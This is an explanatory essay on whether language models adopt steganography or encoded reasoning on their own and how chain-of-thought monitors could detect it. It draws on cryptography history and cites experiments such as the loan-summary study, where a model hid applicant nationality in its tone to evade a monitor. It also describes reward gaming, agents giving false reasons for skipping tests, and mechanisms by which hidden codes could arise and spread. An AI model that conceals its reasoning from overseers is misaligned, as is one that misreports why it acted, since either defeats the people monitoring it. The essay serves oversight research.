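# Whether AI systems adopt steganography by default, and how monitors could detect it

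## Covert channels, steganography and monitors

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that only the intended reader notices it. People have practised it since antiquity, with wax tablets, invisible ink and dotted letters. Developers oversee AI systems partly by reading what they write, so a system that could hide information in its text would get that information past them. Some writers expect AI systems to do this without being trained to. The terms they use come from cryptography and computer security and are older than language models.

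### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, posed a problem in which two accomplices are held in widely separated cells. The warden lets them exchange letters, but his agents carry every letter and he reads them all. He allows this partly because he hopes to fool one of them with a forgery. The prisoners accept his terms because they have an escape to plan. A letter in cipher would give them away at once, so they must hide the plan in letters that the warden can read in full and find harmless.

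Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) recount in *On The Limits of Steganography* that Simmons used the puzzle to disguise a problem that was then classified, the verification of nuclear arms treaties, so that he could bring it to academics' attention. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to place sensors in the other's nuclear facilities. The sensors were allowed to report how many missiles were there but not their location, and the host country had to be sure that the other side's equipment was not secretly sending the location along with the count.

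Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how such smuggling could work. The host holds a key that decrypts every message, and checks that each one contains exactly the report both sides agreed on. Suppose the sender has two secret ways of encrypting a report, and both decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts the message, finds only the expected report, and lets it through. The receiver sees which encryption was used and learns one extra bit, a 0 or a 1. Simmons called this channel "subliminal" because the host cannot detect it even though it lies in the open. He found that in two digital signature schemes, the hidden channel could carry as much information as the open one.

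Simmons remarked that a host who concludes that the message has nothing hidden in it is technically right. The extra information lies in the choice between two equivalent forms. Ordinary prose offers such choices in every sentence, so the puzzle transfers easily from missile sensors to written text.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists had faced a similar problem with programs ten years before Simmons. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but if it passes the data to the program's owner, the leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks.

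Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are crude, such as writing the data into a file that the program's owner collects later. Others are subtler. The program can encode data in the bill for the service, because its owner must receive a copy. It can also alternate between heavy computing and reading from disk, so that a second program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. Lampson reserved the term "covert channels" for this last kind of leak, which uses channels "not intended for information transfer at all", and counted the bill as a legitimate channel that the program misuses. The term has since widened. Simmons was already applying it to a bit hidden inside an authorised message, and it now commonly means any way of passing information that the rules of a system did not provide for or permit. Steganography in text is one kind of covert channel in this wider sense, and encoding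 data in the bill is a close precursor of it.

Lampson observed that a program can use a suitable code to send a message reliably through a noisy channel such as machine load, as long as it has any effect on the machine, however small. The coding makes transmission slower. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

His three remedies follow from this. The first, total isolation, works, but he called it impractical. The second is to let the customer determine what goes into each channel, for instance by computing the bill from a published price list. The third and easiest is to tolerate some leakage but cap its rate. For example, a bill in a suitably restricted format can carry only a few bits, or a few tens of bits.

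### Encryption, steganography and a toy code

Encryption hides the content of a message, while steganography hides its existence. The difference matters whenever the fact of secret communication is itself informative. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a British police force that was worried about criminals listening to its radios. Encrypting the traffic was not enough, because the criminals could still tell that encrypted communications were nearby, and reacted to that.

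In a textbook example of steganography, two correspondents agree that a sentence with an even number of words means 0 and one with an odd number means 1. "The train leaves at noon" has five words and sends a 1, while "The train leaves at noon today" has six and sends a 0. Both sentences look ordinary. The code is slow, since it takes eight sentences to send about one typed character. It is also weak, because any warden who thinks of counting words can read it. Serious schemes are therefore designed on the assumption that the warden knows the method, and their security depends on a secret key that only the sender and receiver have.

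The warden is now usually called a monitor, meaning the person or program that inspects a system's messages or behaviour. A passive monitor only reads what passes through, while an active one may also alter it. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of a wartime-style postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The censor did not need to suspect a code, because changing the wording while keeping the sense was enough to destroy whatever the exact word conveyed. Here it also prompted a reply that revealed that a code was in use. Paraphrasing defeats the word-count code too, since it will often change the count.

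Active monitors can plant messages as well as damage them. By 1586 the English secret police had broken the cipher of Mary Queen of Scots. That year they forged a postscript to one of her letters, asking for the names of the six gentlemen who were to kill Queen Elizabeth, and got the names.

### What a language model writes, and who reads it

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software running the model then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different wordings, all of them normal for that model.

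Models first learn these probabilities from large amounts of mostly human text. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. This reinforces any method that earned a high reward, including methods that nobody intended.

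A chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. In today's reasoning models, it serves as working memory, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). The transformer, the usual architecture, can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it must output a token, so long enough reasoning has to pass through the written text. Reinforcement learning typically rewards the final answer and shapes the chain of thought only indirectly, through whether it helped produce that answer.

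A reward based only on outcomes does not directly punish incriminating reasoning, so a model has less reason to keep its intentions out of its chain of thought. But such a reward does nothing to keep the reasoning legible, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from readable English. They attribute the current legibility to habits that models learn from human text, and add that a model could conceivably give its tokens completely different meanings that people cannot decode. A chain of thought that carries content the model can use but a monitor cannot read is a form of encoded reasoning. Writers disagree about whether this counts as steganography, since the sender and receiver are the same model a few moments apart.

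Developers read chains of thought because models that exploit a flaw in their training or sabotage a task often reveal it there, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper that proposes tests and a metric for this kind of oversight, found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only a model's actions. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the monitor is typically one frontier AI agent that reviews another's actions and reasoning text.

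According to the same sources, this window will probably narrow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. It also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent, though it bases this on two proxies that it calls imperfect. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make models monitorable in tests before release and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Neither trend requires steganography, because a model also becomes harder to monitor when it can do more of its reasoning without writing anything down.

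### Bits, entropy and KL divergence

Claims about hidden channels turn on how much a channel can carry and how visible it is, and both quantities have standard measures.

A bit is a unit of information. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a fair coin landed heads or tails. Identifying one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In general, an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry more information than common ones.

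Entropy is the average number of bits per outcome. Suppose that after the words "The weather today is" a model gives "sunny" a probability of 1/2, and "cold" and "wet" 1/4 each. "Sunny" carries 1 bit and each of the others carries 2, so the entropy is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

If the model were certain of the next word, the entropy would be zero. Entropy measures how much choice there is in the wording of a text, and a sender hides a message through those choices. A sender who must keep every word exactly as probable as it would be in innocent text can hide, on average, no more bits than the text has entropy, so a poem leaves more room for a hidden message than a multiplication table does.

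KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, also in bits. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). In steganography, the comparison is usually with the cover distribution, which gives the probability of each innocent message of a given kind.

The word-count code can serve again. Say that in innocent letters even and odd sentences are equally common, while the prisoners' particular message makes three sentences in four odd. The divergence of the innocent distribution from the coded one is

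½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¾) ≈ 0.50 − 0.29 = 0.21 bits per sentence.

The measure is not symmetric, and the same sum with the roles exchanged gives about 0.19. This is the average evidence, in bits, that each coded sentence gives a warden who knows both distributions and counts words. One sentence is very weak evidence, but fifty independent sentences give him about 9.4 bits, which typically multiplies the odds that a code is in use by around 700.

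If the prisoners encrypt their message first, its 0s and 1s will be about equally common and follow no visible pattern. The divergence in word counts then falls to roughly zero, and the warden learns nothing from counting words, however long he does it. He might still notice a difference in another feature of the text, such as stiff sentences that the writer padded to reach the right length. Formal definitions of a secure hidden channel require a small or zero divergence over the whole message, not just over the one feature a monitor checks.

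### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI systems "can communicate secretly" may mean that a channel exists, that a system uses it, that a monitor would not notice the communication, or that a monitor would not understand it. These claims need different evidence.

A covert channel can exist without anyone using it. Every sentence has an odd or even number of words, so the odd-even channel is present in all prose, even when the writer has never heard of steganography. Lampson's list likewise covers leaks that a program could exploit.

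Using a covert channel also requires a sender who varies the text to match a message and a receiver who responds to the variation. Whether AI systems do this depends largely on their training. UK AISI's research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography* accepts that models could in theory encode information in their outputs, but points out that cryptographically strong methods usually need much deeper computation than a language model performs internally. So it is unclear whether a network could learn these methods, and whether training would push it to.

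Whether a monitor can detect the use of a covert channel depends on the monitor as much as on the channel. Simmons argued that, for the two signature schemes he studied, an outsider would find it as hard to detect the subliminal channel as to break the scheme itself. J. M. Pollard broke one of the schemes in the week after the conference where Simmons presented this work. The channel in that scheme had not changed, but there was no longer any assurance that it was undetectable. A search that finds no hidden messages is therefore evidence against their use only to the extent that it would have found them if they were there.

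Finally, decoding means reading a message, while detection means telling that one is present. Detection often succeeds where decoding fails. The criminals near the British police radios knew what the encrypted traffic meant for them without understanding a word of it, and a statistical test can show that somebody has tampered with an image file without revealing the hidden contents. Anyone can also apply the odd-even rule to an innocent letter and get a string of 0s and 1s, so extracting symbols from a text doesn't prove that it hides a message unless the symbols make sense or predict what the receiver does next. UK AISI raises a version of this problem for language models. Researchers might occasionally get a model to translate its hidden reasoning into plain language, but many of those translations could be false alarms, in which the model confesses to misbehaviour that never took place.

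## What counts as steganography in a language model

Researchers disagree about which hidden content in language models counts as steganography. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) treats it as one of three forms of encoded reasoning. In the steganographic form, the model's reasoning appears to be exactly what one would expect given its task. In the other two, the model drifts into a new language or reasons with concepts so alien that no straightforward translation exists. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably.

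Gibberish is a visible sign that there is something for a monitor to investigate, while ordinary prose with a hidden message gives no such warning. Several disputed cases become clearer if we ask who is hiding what from whom, and whether a reader could tell.

### The loan-application experiment

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge invented loan applications in two steps. The model first read an application and wrote a summary of the factors that mattered, without stating a decision. It then received only that summary and had to answer "accept" or "reject". A separate copy of Flash acted as the monitor, scoring each summary from 0 to 10 for allusions to nationality, and higher scores reduced the model's reward.

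The researchers labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses, flipped 30% of the labels at random, and then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. Decisions based on income and expenses would therefore be right 70% of the time, while those based on nationality would always be right. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

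A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat this score while its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers swapped only the nationality in each application, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that it was relying on nationality to make its decisions.

The model conveyed the information through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, the model credited her with a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when it listed her as English, the model warned of an "extremely low margin" that "needs careful consideration". The model also made fairly good applications look doubtful by dwelling on missing details, such as the applicant's credit history.

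Farquhar and colleagues write that the model learned to "steganographically encode reasoning to evade the monitor". To their knowledge, this was the first demonstration of steganography in a standard reinforcement learning setup for language model agents. The obvious objection is that the slant is not hidden. Anyone who reads the summary of the English teacher's application can see without a key that it is discouraging.

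Anwar and colleagues re-tested the idea with another model, Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained it to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and penalised explicit mentions of nationality. They then gave its summaries to the original version of Qwen. Both versions predicted the loan decision correctly about 88% of the time, and the original gained more from reading the summary. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the model was using a code, but that the code was public because it relied on a sensitivity to tone that probably all language models share, so it does not meet their definition of steganography.

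When they asked for the applicant's nationality instead, both versions scored slightly below chance, at 44% and 46%. Each decision corresponds to one nationality in this data, but a reader who recognises a "reject" summary can infer "English" only by knowing the rule that connects them. A monitor that reads a single summary can therefore see that it leans towards rejection but cannot tell that nationality is the reason.

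The original Gemini model may have gone further. Farquhar and colleagues also gave its summaries to an untrained copy of Flash and compared the copy's reward with the trained model's. Early in training the difference was small, as expected if the summaries were openly slanted. It then grew until the untrained copy earned only about half as much. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the model had found a better way to pass nationality to itself, but one that outside readers could not decode as well. Anwar and colleagues describe this as a move from a public code to a private one, which their own model never made.

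The evidence for a private code is indirect. Farquhar and colleagues trained another model with their own method, MONA, which does not reward a summary for the decision that follows. That model wrote neutral summaries and used no code, yet it had a similar advantage over the untrained copy because it had learned to make better decisions. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of a code. Better evidence is that the first model's decisions depended on nationality and its gap widened as the untrained copy did worse. If the first model did develop a code, it met the definition of steganography later in training but not early on.

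### Codewords in plain view

In an exercise that Anwar and colleagues adapted from work by Skaf and colleagues, a model tracks a coin through a series of flips and writes "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A reader without the list of codewords can't tell which side the coin is on. But this is a cipher rather than steganography, because the reader can see that the text contains a code when those words appear in a calculation about coins.

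The same two codewords would make a small steganographic scheme in a letter about a beach holiday, where "sun" would attract no attention. Whether a code is steganographic therefore depends on how well it fits the text that carries it.

### Strange and illegible wording

Some reasoning models write chains of thought that people struggle to read, although nobody trained them to use a code. The best-known examples come from OpenAI's o3. *A Concrete Roadmap* describes its unusual terminology as a distinct dialect. The model uses "watchers" for people who might be reading its reasoning, and some passages turn into strings of words such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions".

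*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange words in a model's chain of thought, and these can occur together. Only one is deliberate obfuscation. The words might instead belong to a more efficient private language, or they might be filler that helps the model when it is stuck. They might come from natural drift in the model's vocabulary, or from a conflict between habits learned in different training tasks. Or they might be accidental leftovers, because reinforcement learning can reward meaningless words along with the good reasoning they happened to follow.

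Deleting the words should hurt the model's performance a great deal if they are a working language, but little or not at all if they are leftovers. Some evidence supports the leftovers explanation. Researchers at Meta found that gibberish usually lowers reward and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase later when some successful attempts happen to contain it (quoted in the comments on 1a3orn's post). Caleb Biddulph, a co-author of the loan experiment, argues in a comment on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* that o3's style drifted because nothing held it to a human one. He doubts that the wording is efficient, since an efficient language would be unlikely to repeat the same word several times in a row.

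Other evidence suggests that odd text can be useful to a model. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, the model's performance dropped slightly, so mixing languages may have helped it reason.

Researchers can also mistake a technical fault for a property of the model. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported high rates of illegible reasoning in R1. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist re-ran the experiment through a different hosting company. The grading model had originally given about a fifth of R1's chains of thought an illegibility score of 7 or more. In the re-run, none scored above 5, and R1 answered slightly more questions correctly. On the questions that had produced the most illegible reasoning, its error rate fell from 78% to 48%. A badly configured host had apparently damaged the model. Jose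 accepted that bad setups had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence, but pointed out that illegible text could still help a model even if legible text would help it more.

Faulty hosting can't explain every case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes their reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. A *System Card* passage reprinted in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* reports illegible reasoning during long attempts in a few training environments. Its sample, which seems to come from a card game, is full of card symbols, arrows and skull emojis, with an occasional "verdammt" (German for "damn").

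According to the same passage, the model typically switched back to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. A mundane explanation is that tools and people need input in a form they can use, while only the model has to understand its notes to itself. The switch could also look like concealment, but the strange text remained in the transcripts, and Anthropic's review of several hundred thousand of them found little sign of deceptive actions.

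Strange wording may appear without any attempt to hide information. It is encoded reasoning if it carries content that the model uses, which is still uncertain for much of it. It isn't steganography, because any reader notices the strangeness at once.

### Reasoning that nobody writes down

A model can also reason without producing any text. *On Thinkish* describes research projects, such as Coconut and Huginn, that let a model think in vectors (long lists of numbers) and write English only when it has finished. Researchers call this "neuralese". Ordinary models do some unwritten reasoning too. Anthropic reports that its model does not always put into words its awareness of being tested or its reasoning about how a task will be graded.

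This case does not count as steganography because no message carries the reasoning that the monitor misses. It may still be worse for oversight than a code would be, since no analysis of the text could recover the reasoning, and developers would have to examine the model's internal activity instead.

Filler text is a borderline case. A commenter on 1a3orn's post describes GPT-5 chains of thought, published by the AI testing organisation METR, that contained long runs of dots, nearly all in blocks of sixteen. A block that is always the same carries no information, though producing it might let the model do more computation. If the number of dots varied with what the model had worked out, and the model later used that number, the dots would be a code.

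### Explanations that are not the real reason

A coding agent might skip a test because skipping tests has earned it reward, and write that the test is outside the scope of the task. Every word of this explanation is legible and has its usual meaning, but the explanation is false. It hides the agent's real reason and, if it is plausible, also keeps the reader from suspecting that anything is hidden.

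A false explanation can go unnoticed, just as a steganographic message can, but it contains no hidden second message. It gives the agent's later steps no information that it doesn't also give the monitor, so a search for codes would find nothing. A monitor can expose it by comparing the explanation with the agent's behaviour.

The loan summaries are somewhat like this too. They cite thin margins and missing credit histories, which sound like sensible reasons for caution, but the actual cause of the caution is nationality. Swapping the nationalities revealed this without any decoding.

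### Whether steganography requires intent

Simmons's prisoners hide their plan on purpose, but A. Ray's 2022 blog post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, does not require intent. Ray used the term for any case where a system encodes information in its chain of thought in ways that humans cannot observe. The system need not be deceptive, actively hide anything, or understand what others know or believe. Training can favour a pattern of wording because it improves results, whether or not the model represents the pattern as a secret.

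An accident in the loan experiment supports Ray's view. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of its summaries and encoded it in their tone. The researchers think the model tended not to mention nationality before this training began, and that this shaped what it learned. In that run, at least, the model had no penalty to avoid, so "to evade the monitor" describes an effect of the behaviour better than its cause.

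The formal definitions that grew out of the prisoners' problem consider only how messages differ statistically from innocent ones, not intent. Anwar and colleagues instead compare how much a message helps its intended receiver with how much it helps a trusted reader who lacks the code. They acknowledge that this comparison can't distinguish deliberate hiding from the trusted reader being less capable. Their remedy is to try several readers of different ability. If even very capable readers miss what the receiver gets, a code becomes the more likely explanation, although this doesn't show that anyone meant to create one.

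A definition of steganography that leaves out intent needs another criterion, or it would cover nearly all text, since even innocent prose contains the odd-even channel. Whether a receiver uses the signal is a better test than intent, and researchers can check this by changing the suspected signal and seeing whether the receiver's behaviour changes.

Intent still affects what a monitor should expect. A model that hides information on purpose could switch codes when it suspects it has been discovered, or deliberately do badly in an audit. A model that hides information only through an accidental habit will not do either, though further training might replace that habit with another that is just as hard to see.

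### A working definition

A text is steganographic if it looks like an ordinary text of its kind but carries information that its receiver uses and that a similarly capable monitor without the code does not notice. The sender need not intend this. The open slant in the loan summaries does not count, because such a monitor would notice it. The original monitor missed it only because its instructions limited it to looking for references to nationality.

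Whether a text counts as steganographic depends on the monitor, so the same text can stop being steganographic when monitors improve. Encoded reasoning is broader than steganography in that it includes ciphers and private jargon whose presence is obvious. It is also narrower, because it covers only what a model writes for its own later use, while steganography can also carry messages from one model to another.

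## The argument that hidden channels arise by default

Two pieces of informal writing argue for expecting steganography that nobody asked for. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, by A. Ray, explains how training could fill a model's written reasoning with information that people don't see. The essayist Gwern Branwen made a similar case in a comment on a November 2022 post by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger. Roger had argued that models trained only to predict text would reason visibly, but that reinforcement learning could end this. Gwern's comment, written soon after the release of ChatGPT, described how that might happen and told readers to take it more or less for granted that steganography, or something stranger, would emerge within a few years.

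Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. Ordinary text has room to spare, because a writer can vary the wording without changing the apparent meaning.
2. Information hidden in the wording can raise a model's reward.
3. Whoever scores the text does not penalise a pattern they cannot see.
4. Training can build a code out of small accidents, with no plan behind it.
5. Once a code exists, it persists and spreads to later models through the text they learn from.

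If all five claims are true, a hidden channel can arise without a scheming model or an unusual training method. Text almost certainly has room to carry extra information. The argument depends most on the claims about reward and about small accidents, which are also the easiest to doubt.

### Room to spare in ordinary text

Ray uses the term "null space" for the freedom to vary wording without changing the meaning much. "I'm hungry", "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack" mean much the same thing, so a writer can choose between them for some other reason. Word order, punctuation and sentence structure offer similar choices. In *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, Motwani and colleagues (2024) make the same point about messages between AI agents. They expect channels that combine text with other media to have even more capacity.

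Commenters on Ray's post doubted that the null space is as large as it looks. One pointed out that people do infer things from such choices, including the speaker's mood and character. Another objected that a language model also assigns different probabilities to the three phrasings, so if it began to favour one of them, the change would be measurable. Ray agreed that the relevant null space is the one within the model's own distribution of texts. But Ray expected that distribution to come closer to human judgements of what sounds normal as models improved, and predicted that people who compared many samples of a model's reasoning would find them largely similar.

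These objections reduce the room for hidden messages but don't eliminate it, and the premise only requires that some exists. The premise doesn't establish much, though, since the odd-even channel exists in all prose and hardly anyone uses it. Some parts of a text also have more room than others. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) recommend watching the parts of an AI agent's work where the choices are supposed to be arbitrary, such as the names of variables in a program.

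### When hidden content would earn reward

Gwern's account begins with a weakness of early chatbots. GPT-3 usually answered hard, multi-step questions immediately, because in most human text an answer comes straight after a question. Its answers were often wrong because it had only a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, to solve an unfamiliar problem. It did much better when it wrote out its steps.

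Developers then trained such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine the reward. Gwern supposed that raters like answers to be both short and correct, but that the model could answer correctly only at length.

His solution uses idle computation. A standard model does a full forward pass for every token, including the predictable words of a polite preamble. If small variations in the preamble could record intermediate results, the model could work through the problem while writing the preamble and then state the correct answer. The rater would see a short, correct reply and approve it.

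One reader replied that feedback was making answers longer, not shorter. GPT-4, for example, correctly said that a circle and a triangle can cross at up to six points, then explained its answer step by step anyway. The reader suggested that a developer who wanted brevity could let one model work at length and have another summarise the result. The reader added that a preamble varied enough to carry the working would have to be long, which raters would also dislike. Gwern answered that chatbots' standard phrases already vary a good deal. He also thought the tuned model should be compared with an untuned model of similar accuracy, which would ramble much more.

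Gwern's argument applies less well to today's reasoning models, which do their working in a chain of thought and then write a separate answer that can be short however long the working was. Some pressure for brevity remains, because long chains of thought cost money and a developer may penalise their length, as Gwern expected. But a length penalty would reward any dense writing, including open use of abbreviations and private shorthand, and the result wouldn't have to look like ordinary prose. In Gwern's original case, the code had to sit inside an answer that a person would read and like.

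A commenter on Ray's post questioned why training would reward hiding information at all, since a model that knows the answer can give it, and a model that knows a relevant fact can state it and carry on. The commenter saw some exceptions. A model that takes notes on a passage and later has to answer questions from the notes alone could benefit from packing extra information into their wording. A model that splits a question among copies of itself might slip the original question into the parts. Ray's proposed experiment sets up a similar situation by giving a model useful information at the start and removing it from later steps. It then measures how much better the model does than one that never had the information.

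Even in these cases, plain notes would work as well as coded ones unless something discouraged plain notes. Ray answered that training can discourage them when they are unusual. Training often penalises a model for departing from its original behaviour, and some useful moves, such as inventing a new term, are unlikely under that behaviour. Hiding the same information in familiar wording might then incur a smaller penalty. Ray called this more speculative than the rest of the argument and conceded that straightforward reasoning would mostly stay in the open.

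The loan-application run with the accidentally reversed penalty offers some support for Ray's point, because the model did not learn to communicate openly even though it was rewarded for openness. However, it learned a fairly obvious slant instead, in a task designed so that only nationality predicted every decision.

Gwern also expected hidden content because, he argued, developers can have at most two of three things: superhuman performance, a written record that accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and a record that people can read. His example was the chess endgame table, a database of perfect moves for positions with few pieces left. It covers far too many positions for any short explanation, so a readable account of the moves would have to leave out most of the reasons. This is a good argument that readable reasoning will become incomplete, but a weaker one for steganography,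 because the missing reasons could stay inside the network and never enter the text in any form.

### Scorers who cannot see the code

In Gwern's story, human raters approve of the coded answer because they notice only that it is short and correct. The reward model, a program that learns to predict their ratings, also fails to detect the code. Ray made a related point about researchers, who mostly measured how well models performed and were unlikely to discover hidden information unless they looked for it or it made the prose worse. In the worst case, even looking might not help. Motwani and colleagues warn that a monitor without access to a model's internals may be unable to detect covert communication, and that giving monitors more access may be expensive or technically infeasible.

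*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting how much information a hidden channel carries may not limit the harm it does. The paper returns to Lampson's example of a program that leaks a customer's data through its bill. Suppose the customer manages to cap the leak at a few bits. An ordinary program would not use those bits for any particular fact. But if the program and its owner can both reason about the data, and both know which fact would do the most damage, they can use all the bits to convey it. A single bit is enough to reveal whether a person has a certain diagnosis.

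Schroeder de Witt also argues that nobody can, in practice, find and remove every covert channel in a sufficiently capable system that learned its behaviour from experience. His reasons are that such systems have no complete specification to check them against and that an observer usually can't predict which conventions they will settle on.

This is still a weaker claim than "no outside limit". Schroeder de Witt accepts that the old limits on information still hold, and he lists the conditions under which they also limit harm: the sender may not be strategic, the two parties may lack the common knowledge to single out a damaging fact, or the remaining capacity may be too small to convey it. An ordinary cap on capacity often works when harm depends on many details rather than one. His note also starts from agents that already choose what to leak, so it is mostly about how much damage a hidden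 channel could do, not whether training would produce one.

The premise that scorers are blind has a similar gap. It explains why a code would survive once it existed, but not why one would arise. A scorer who ignores commas gives a model no reason to move them from where its other habits put them. Training would arrange them into a message only if the message improved something the scorer does measure, so the argument again depends on reward. The rest of training is also not blind in the same way, since a penalty for straying from the original model applies to every token, including those the scorer ignores.

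### Reaching a code by accident

Roger's post gives a reason to think that a model could not simply devise a code, even a useful one. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can perform only a few hundred operations in a row for each token. Roger argued that deception needs many more, because a deceiver has to work out how the overseer would react in various circumstances. A model that can't do this within one forward pass must do it in writing, where the overseer can read it. Roger compared this to trying to deceive five-year-olds who can watch all your thoughts from the beginning.

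A model that has learned only from human text has also seen very few examples of reasoning that people couldn't decipher if they tried. So it would have to think of a reason to hide its thoughts and then a method, and both would show up in its chain of thought before the hiding began.

Visible reasoning is useful only if someone reads it. One commenter imagined a model that produced a terabyte of reasoning a minute, so its developers could do little more than search for suspicious words. Roger replied two years later that experts could read a small random sample while a weaker model screened the rest and referred suspicious cases to them.

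Roger's argument also depends on how much a model can do without writing, and that amount is growing. He limited the argument to models trained purely on prediction. He expected reinforcement learning to teach steganography, so he and Gwern agree about nearly every model now in use. His argument does make it unlikely that a model would silently plan a code. The default argument therefore holds only if training can produce a code that no one, including the model, planned.

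In the process Ray describes, a developer samples many chains of thought from a model, keeps the ones that led to good results, trains the model on them, and repeats. At first, where several wordings would do, the choice among them is random. By chance, some choices correlate with facts relevant to the task, and the chains containing them succeed slightly more often. Training on those chains strengthens the correlation. Ray stresses that this doesn't require sophisticated reinforcement learning, only that the model's successful outputs go back into its training data.

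Gwern describes how a hidden channel could develop one bit at a time. In the example, a model has to multiply 42 by 42 and assigns similar probabilities to two candidate answers. A small word in its preamble happens to tilt it slightly towards the lower one, which is correct. The reward then makes the model more likely both to use that word and to choose the lower number after using it. Later, a second accidental pattern lets the model distinguish four candidates, and more such patterns accumulate until the preamble carries perhaps 25 bits.

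However, one lucky success does not produce a lasting association. On the next question the higher candidate may be right, and then the same association reduces the model's reward. If the word has no relation to which candidate is correct, the gains and losses cancel out. The association increases reward on average only if the model's use of the word already reflects some knowledge of the answer that is not otherwise available when it chooses.

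Suppose that it does, but only slightly, so that following the word gives the right candidate 51% of the time instead of 50%. Over n questions, luck alone typically moves the success rate by about 0.5/√n. For an edge of 0.01 to be twice as large as that,

n = (2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01)² = 10,000.

So it takes about ten thousand questions of this kind to distinguish the edge clearly from luck. Training can reinforce a correlation before it is statistically significant, and large training runs include far more attempts than that, so the model could still learn from weak correlations. But they compete with much stronger signals. During the same ten thousand questions, the model is also learning to multiply or to write its steps down, and either would make the code unnecessary.

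The sender must also learn to write a code and the receiver to read it, and neither skill is useful without the other. In *Some negative steganography results* (2023), Roger reported quick experiments that failed to teach models to hide even one bit. He compared the difficulty to learning XOR, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so that neither input predicts the result by itself. Neural networks can learn XOR, but they learn simpler relationships first. Roger expected better training setups to succeed. Gwern's answer is that the sender and receiver are the same network, which already contains an enormous number of accidental associations between words and guesses. That makes it more plausible that a model could learn to hide one bit, but it doesn't show that the model would learn to hide more.

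Going from hiding a bit to hiding a line of reasoning may be the larger obstacle. Schulz and colleagues point out that a model has to produce a behaviour before reinforcement learning can reinforce it. In their reinforcement learning tests, a model readily learned to hide a message it had been given, and to reason in an undisguised code, but it did not reliably learn to reason inside innocent-looking text, except on a task full of arbitrary choices. Training on worked examples, which removes the need to discover the behaviour, often did teach hidden reasoning on an ordinary task, but where it succeeded it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as teaching the model to hide a given message. Small steps can therefore lead to a working code in some kinds of text, but a model's ability to hide messages and to reason in code is poor evidence that it will learn to combine the two.

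### How a code could persist and spread

The last step in Gwern's argument is that the code can spread to other models. People post chatbots' answers online, and developers collect them as training data. If some of these answers contain a code that reveals the conclusion in advance, a new model learning to predict the text will do better if it learns the code. This is true even if the new model can solve the problem itself, because the old model sometimes got it wrong and only the code reveals which mistake it was about to make. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the new model's use of the code, which doesn't have to arise by chance again.

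A code would therefore need to arise only once. If each training run independently has a 1% chance of producing one by accident, there is a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred runs will. Gwern also expected larger models to pick up a code from fewer examples. He thought users would deliberately supply some examples by sharing tricks for getting forbidden requests past a chatbot's safeguards.

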